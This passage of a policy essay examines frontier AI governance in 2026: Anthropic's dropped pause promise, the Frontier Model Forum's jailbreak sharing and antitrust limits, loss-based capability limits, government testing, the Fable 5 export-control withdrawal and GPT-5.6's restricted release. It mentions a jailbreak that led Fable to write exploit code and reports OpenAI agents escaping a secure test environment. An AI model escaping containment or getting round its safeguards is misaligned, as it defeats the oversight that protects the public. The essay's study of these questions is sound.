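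Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections match theirs.

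Neither promise applies when several companies are close together in AI development and one of them is careless. In that situation, Anthropic's policy commits it only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic considers the situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is also when a promise to stop would hurt the company most.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic argues that, because catastrophic risk depends on all developers, if one stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That description has some merit. Risk Reports were new, as were public safety goals against which the company grades its own progress,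 and an April revision gave the trust its power to request outside reviews.

One of the Future of Life Institute's graders nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The graders also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own commitments to pause. They still gave Anthropic the best framework grade. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 was almost the same as its 2.64 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), although the institute had since changed some indicators.

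Anthropic is probably right that its rivals would not stop just because it did, but a pause could still do good indirectly. If a leading company halted work that was making it money, governments would have strong evidence that it took the danger seriously, and rivals would have to explain why they continued. Every other frontier developer can also use Anthropic's reasoning, and if each cites the others as its reason to continue, no one stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause under verifiable terms, but according to the institute no company has committed to go first.

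It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise. The company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it required a great sacrifice. It is also unclear whether the change is consistent with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as the commitments require. But they allow companies to change their "approaches" to safety, which may not include withdrawing from the central promise to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control.

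### Internal checks and the departures from OpenAI

Because no outside body rules on such questions, a lot depends on who inside a company can object. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and advises the leadership. Stelling and colleagues gave this arrangement 90%, one of the highest marks in their study, but the leadership can make decisions without the group. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

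Such arrangements work only if people who know enough to object stay and use them, and OpenAI has lost many of its safety leaders. The Next Web traces the pattern to May 2024, when the company dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a successor team in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had both left by August.

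David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October 2026. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that he had called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because outsiders learn about OpenAI's models largely from the reports he oversaw. But he was describing the company's culture, not a specific broken commitment, and OpenAI's reply was just as general. The departures are a reason to look more closely at OpenAI, but they don't establish that it violated its framework.

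### Whether frameworks deserve the attention

Some critics think outsiders should give company policies much less attention. They argue that training frontier models takes enormous sums, which come from investors and computing providers who expect a return. A company that gave up large profits for safety would lose that support to a less cautious rival. Its leaders may sincerely want to keep their promises, but on this view they can do so only while it costs the company little money.

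The critics also doubt that public pressure can make up for the lack of enforcement. Meta, for example, had no framework in mid-2024 and seemed to suffer little for it. Writing the frameworks into law would solve the enforcement problem, but legislators would start from an outline that the companies had drafted. Meanwhile, politicians may take the frameworks as a sign that someone is already dealing with the danger. The critics conclude that attention should go to lawmakers, who should treat the companies' policy advice as lobbying.

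The retreat from pause commitments in 2026 is roughly what this argument predicts. But frameworks that companies can abandon are more useful than the argument implies. Once a company has published a detailed safeguard, its competitors find it harder to claim that the same measure is impractical, even if the company later drops it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have also become a foundation for binding law.

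The worry about starting from the companies' outline is better founded. A legislature that took the strongest provision on each point from the 12 frameworks would get a standard three times as demanding as the median framework. That standard would still score only 54% on SaferAI's benchmark.

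## The Frontier Model Forum and the antitrust limits on cooperation

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while rivals carried on. The leading developers could avoid that problem by acting together, and most of them already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which might help them do so. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published research, guidance and an agreement to share warnings, but nothing on when members should jointly hold a model back. American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, would make it risky for them to agree on this.

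### A trade body run by its members

The Forum is a non-profit but not a charity. Its tax status is 501(c)(6), the American category for trade associations and similar bodies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives form the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The founders also planned an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum now lists only the executive director and the operating board in its account of its governance, so outsiders appear to have no formal role in running it.

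To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Models improve so quickly that a company can meet this test without being among the leaders. Even so, the Forum had only six members in June 2026, when its director listed them for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Non-members included Mistral, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the Chinese developers.

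Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is guidance on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, model security and safety frameworks. In early 2025 it published briefs on how to set thresholds in safety frameworks and how to report the results of biological tests. In 2026 it added a report on managing cyber risks and a brief on security for AI agents. Meserole said the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security.

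Some of this guidance may end up in formal standards. Meserole said the Forum contributes to standards efforts, and pointed to a project at INCITS, an American standards body, to standardise frameworks for managing frontier AI risks. A published standard would give regulators and courts a more definite reference than six companies' separate policies. It would also continue the pattern of companies writing the first draft of rules that later apply to them.

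The Forum's links with government testers look weaker. The Forum reserves board seats for members, so neither CAISI nor UK AISI has one. Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers already had their own voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI, and described these separately from the Forum's sharing agreement. Officials therefore learn about a model mainly from the company that built it.

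The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he would not advocate specific measures, but he advised lawmakers to strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that companies help define which incidents they must report, and that deadlines leave time for thorough analysis. There are sensible arguments for all of this advice. For example, a vague definition can overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But following the advice would also give members more say over their duties, or lighten them. The advice is an attempt to influence policy, even if the Forum does not count it as lobbying.

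### How the information-sharing agreement works

Before it had a formal agreement, the Forum arranged some warnings between members case by case. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for instance, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrowly limited to risks to national security and public safety. It covers three kinds of information:

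- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- Threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, including who they are and how they attack.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or the ability to act autonomously.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety or security. These include testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing flaws in their own systems. If one member finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to enhance a virus, another member could try the prompt on its own models and train a filter to block it, but could not use the information to win the first member's customers.

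News of a dangerous capability is also commercially sensitive. A company that warns rivals that its unreleased model can find serious software flaws unaided also reveals how advanced its research is. The limits on use are meant to make such warnings less commercially harmful to the company. None of the three categories covers prices, release dates or decisions to pause, the subjects most likely to cause antitrust problems.

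In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It planned to try sharing with other frontier companies next, and by May it was also exploring what it might share with governments.

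Outsiders cannot easily tell how much good this has done. The Forum wrote in May that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gave no figures and described no particular fix. The full agreement is not public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment that welcomed the Forum's work, pointed out that this made it impossible to say how anyone would enforce the agreement, if at all. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but much less reason to withhold the terms on which its members exchange them.

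The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information with one another continuously and by choice, whereas they report incidents to a public authority after something has gone wrong, usually because a law requires it. Only reporting gives an official the chance to question the company. Sharing may make models safer, but it does not make a company accountable in Bovens's sense, because the rivals who receive the information are not responsible for judging its conduct.

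### Little power over a careless member

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out what a company must show to join. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also commit to at least three years of funding and have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

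That last condition is easy to meet, because almost any company would say it might delay a model. Anthropic was still a member in June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause even if rivals did not.

The published criteria mention no penalty for a member that later ignores the Forum's guidance. The Forum cannot fine a company, inspect its systems against its will or order it to withhold a model. It might be able to expel a member, but the company could keep releasing models and would no longer receive warnings that might make those models safer. A board of fellow members would decide whether to discipline a company, and any of those members could later face discipline themselves.

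Members may still influence one another informally, though their higher scores on the White House commitments are only weak evidence of it.

The Partnership on AI, also a non-profit, is older and broader than the Forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it later admitted universities, media organisations and civil society groups alongside companies. People who might be harmed by AI therefore have representatives in its discussions, which they lack at the Forum. However, its size and openness make it a poor place to share a working jailbreak. Membership also doesn't guarantee influence. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership's guidance, like the Forum's, is not binding on companies.

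### Why safety is a weak defence in antitrust law

Letting the Forum penalize its members could create a legal problem. If six competitors agreed to punish any member that released a model too soon, a court might treat them as a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the worst of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

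A violation of the Act requires an agreement, so a company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September 2026, after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment. If OpenAI made that decision alone, the pause did not violate antitrust law, even if customers wanted a new model sooner.

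Safety is a weak antitrust defence for rivals that agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and produce dangerous structures. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

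An AI developer that says competition forces everyone to release models too early is making much the same argument. It could try to distinguish its case by saying that customers want safe models, so an agreement on safety improves the product and increases demand. That might work for an agreement to run certain tests, but it would be harder to apply to an agreement that simply kept better models off the market.

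### From sharing warnings to asking for a law

Sharing information about threats is among the safest ways for AI companies to cooperate under antitrust law. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to information exchanges between competitors, and worry most about information that helps companies coordinate, such as future prices. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The following year, Congress added a temporary antitrust exemption for exchanging cyber threat indicators.

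Those measures dealt with hacking, and they fit less well when a company wants to warn others that a model can help with biological weapons. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. His request is reasonable, because a lawyer who is unsure whether a warning is legal will tend to advise against sending it.

Competitors may also agree on a technical standard, such as a common test of whether a model helps users make biological weapons. Courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason too, and a 2004 statute reduces the damages that qualifying standards bodies face. To qualify, a body needs open procedures and a balance of interests, which would be difficult for a group of six developers. Broader membership would make it easier to qualify and would also be more democratic.

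The danger is that companies write a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. An AI safety standard that only a company with a vast computing budget could meet would invite similar suspicion.

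An agreement to delay products carries the most legal risk because it deprives customers of something that competition would have given them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, under an arrangement the companies had presented as cooperation on a public problem. They settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the case set no precedent, but it shows why officials distrust rivals who slow down technology in the public's name. An AI slowdown would have a different purpose because its supporters want to prevent harm by holding back the dangerous product itself.

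Companies that jointly ask the government for a law, by contrast, have strong protection from antitrust liability. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railways seeking laws against their trucking competitors. It held that the Sherman Act does not forbid such joint campaigns, even if the companies hope to damage a rival. The protection does not cover sham petitions, in which a company uses the process itself to harass a competitor without really seeking the result. AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a pause, although they might break the law by agreeing to one among themselves.

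Antitrust law is strictest when companies agree privately to restrain themselves and most lenient when they lobby for laws that reflect their preferences. This leniency has a good democratic justification, because legislators can reject a bad proposal and voters can remove the legislators. But it means antitrust law offers little protection against the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described.

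### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and improve safety. He thought it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. He said officials would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

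OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that companies did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible, because the antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Comparing methods for monitoring AI agents carries little risk, but Amodei's caution is justified if they discuss how long each will wait before training its next model.

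Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. As Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies largely made their deal in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said they agreed with Amodei. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable.

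The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Citing it is shrewd because courts often infer a secret agreement when companies do something that would make no sense for any of them alone. The safety argument for acting together is that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. If that argument is persuasive, it also makes any simultaneous slowdown look more like the result of a deal.

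The plaintiffs still have a difficult case. Publicly agreeing with an essay is not obviously the same as promising to do what it recommends, and Altman named no limit or date in his reply. Subscribers would also have to show that the alleged deal made their service worse. As far as press reports show, the court had not ruled on any of this by early December 2026.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing itself down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs thus present the suit as a defence of public oversight as well as of subscribers' money. But the suit could discourage useful cooperation well before any judgment, because the threat of triple damages makes companies careful about what they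 discuss.

### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, before Amodei raised the idea (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). After the essay, the administration was hostile. Trump rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reported. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a "broad" exemption, although Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver.

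Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible. A company that believes it cannot safely stop alone might prefer a law that binds everyone, and want permission to coordinate until one passes. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense if the exemption replaced the law, because the companies would then control both the limits and the exceptions to them.

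Critics of the companies share some of that suspicion but don't reject all cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the demand for an exemption a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they are a sample of informed opinion and not a survey of the profession. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. They gave several reasons:

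- One said the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation, and warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.
- Another thought a standards organisation could address safety concerns under existing law.
- A third feared that officials would start to excuse harm to competition whenever it served some other social goal. This respondent cited the engineers' case and wanted guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.
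- One favoured regulating AI before release, on the grounds that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

At least one respondent would have accepted an exemption, and thought any explicit coordination needed either that or guidance.

Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Either would be useful for a scheme like the Forum's, whose categories and permitted uses are specific enough for an official to assess. One respondent asked for prompt replies, and another doubted that today's agencies were capable of doing the job.

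The agencies also had no current general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the agencies were still working on a revision.

An agency can issue guidance saying that it will not sue, and its view may influence a judge, but it cannot stop subscribers from suing, as the September suit shows. Only legislation can remove that risk. Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, would therefore probably be enough for threat sharing and test standards, where private plaintiffs have a weak case anyway. It would not do much to reassure companies that wanted to agree on a pause.

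Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give companies different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may threaten national defence. Companies that keep to the agreement then have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials would control the terms, which partly addresses the worry about private deals, but this route depends on a president who wants the companies to cooperate.

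### A proposed limit on capabilities

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a more concrete plan. He proposed that labs adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they were better able to understand and monitor AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, summarised and answered the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

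Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Its loss is the average, over a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10 and its loss is about 2.30. If that probability rises to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8 and its loss to about 2.08. Because loss falls as the model improves, a limit on capability would be a minimum loss that labs would not go below until their monitoring had improved.

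Unlike limits on computing power, the measure captures improvements in efficiency. A METR commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it to compute for this reason but was not sure it was the right metric.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Labs could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which it would not cover.

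These objections are serious. A lab at the limit could stop improving its pretrained model and spend the savings on training the existing one to hack better. The model would become more dangerous without any change in its loss. Labs would also have to measure loss on the same text, keep that text out of their training data, and let someone verify the result. Pachocki seems to have expected some of these problems, since he proposed combining loss with other measurements.

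The plan becomes legally riskier as it moves from measurement to restraint. Pachocki and Kaplan each published their company's figures, so they were available to customers, researchers and officials as well as competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that rivals could tell from the figures where OpenAI stood, but past loss is much less useful for coordinating a market than future prices or release dates. Anthropic had already published other figures on its own, including the share of its AI research done by AI and how it divides its computing power (Anthropic, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). If the companies agreed on how to calculate loss, they would be setting a technical standard, which would probably be lawful under the rule of reason.

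The serious risk begins when labs agree on a limit and promise not to exceed it. Kaplan is careful to say that labs could "individually" use the measure and each adopt "common limits". A company that chooses a limit because of its own safety concerns is acting lawfully and may explain its choice publicly. But if several competitors announced the same limit in the same week, after their leaders had urged one another to do so, the subscribers' lawyers would have a stronger case than the one they filed in September.

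The antitrust risk could depend on how the companies word their promises. Under Pachocki's proposal, a lab would wait until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone, which gives each company a reason to stop that does not depend on what its rivals do. The law clearly permits such a commitment, but companies would be less likely to keep it than a promise to wait only as long as competitors also waited. That conditional promise would also be easier for a business to make, but much easier for a plaintiff to attack.

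The charge of "moat-digging" fits this proposal less well than it fits a licence to train models. A limit on loss would bind the leaders first and give those behind them time to catch up. It could still protect the leaders if going past the limit required safeguards that only the richest companies could afford, so much would depend on who wrote those requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies were planning their own authority, modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA works under a federal agency that must approve its rules.

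## Government testing of models by agreement with their developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings, but officials who want to check a model for themselves need access to it. American developers have given the government that access by agreement since 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration added a second voluntary testing scheme and also put heavy pressure on individual companies by other means.

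### What the testers receive

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and study how to evaluate and reduce their risks. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the memoranda were not legally binding.

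In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists his examples: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He did not mention societal risks such as bias, which the 2023 White House pledge had covered.

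Testing grew under the new name. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what an attacker could do after getting past them. Tests of the safeguarded model show how good the safeguards are, but a model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use knowledge that they could not share with a company. Few independent researchers can test models under comparable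 conditions.

The agreements give CAISI much less influence over what developers do after testing. NIST lists their aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand what AI can do. Neither of its announcements mentions a power to delay a release or a duty to publish results. Under the agreements as described, a developer could release a model despite an alarming result. In Bovens's terms, CAISI can question a company and form a judgement, but any consequences have to come from elsewhere.

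### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second testing scheme, focused on hacking and run mainly by security agencies. The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

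The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Work with the government to choose the partners who get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

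The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part. The period comes before release to trusted partners, although Fortune (2026) described it as coming before "broader release". If a developer then spends two months with those partners before a public launch, the government could see the model three months before the public does.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the reduction "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He added that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as voluntary in form but said it built significant machinery for oversight. It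 also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but this overlooks CAISI's work.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Agencies therefore cannot base a licensing requirement on the order, but they could still impose one if another law allowed it, because the order expressly preserves the powers other laws give them. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

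### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

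On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but its information-sharing agreement did not prevent the finding from leading to a dispute with the government.

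Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is relevant because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks only what attackers can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its newest products were offline. The result also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and someone might have used the same technique to find worse ones.

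The company then trained a new classifier to detect the technique and reports a success rate of over 99%. Fable now also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is a rare public description of a government test alongside the developer's fix, but it comes from the developer and includes no figures from CAISI. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the case for withdrawing the model looks weak, unless officials had undisclosed evidence.

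On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued existing practice. Anthropic did not describe any of them as a condition for lifting the controls, but it was in a poor position to refuse.

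### A licence without a licensing law

The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often done so for semiconductors bound for China, but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote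 access. One of the two legal grounds for the letter concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The letter worked quickly because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls or rents, and could turn off access. Nobody could turn off access to a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Export controls used in this way therefore place the most restriction on the developers that keep the tightest control of their models.

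Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would probably suit Anthropic better than sudden letters, but it would also give the government a standing power that it lacks under the testing agreements. A company pursuing corrosive capture, which aims at weaker rules or none, would not be expected to support such a power.

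The companies were meanwhile drafting a standard for such cases. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic proposed four criteria:

- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- How many different offensive tasks it works for.
- How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- How easily someone could find or obtain it.

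A shared scale would help officials decide when to intervene, and each criterion is sensible. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the first criterion would count against intervention in a case like Amazon's, so Anthropic's draft would have helped the company in the dispute it had just been through.

### OpenAI's restricted release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the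 launch, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration lifted the restrictions in early July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave 9 July as the general release date. The restricted period lasted about two weeks.

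Fortune reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This appears to be legally correct, since OpenAI acted on a request. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company as writing that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", and that it was cooperating because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI apparently expected that refusing would delay the model for longer. Two weeks earlier, it had seen the Commerce Department force a rival's models offline within hours. That example could have influenced OpenAI's answer even if no official threatened the company.

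The episode can also be seen more favourably. Officials asked for a delay, tested the model and let the release go ahead when they were satisfied, and the public waited about two weeks. A licensing agency might have taken much longer. But no published rule set how long the restriction could last, which tests the model had to pass or who could appeal. OpenAI itself pointed out that it and the government were working before the standards called for in the June order were ready.

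### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

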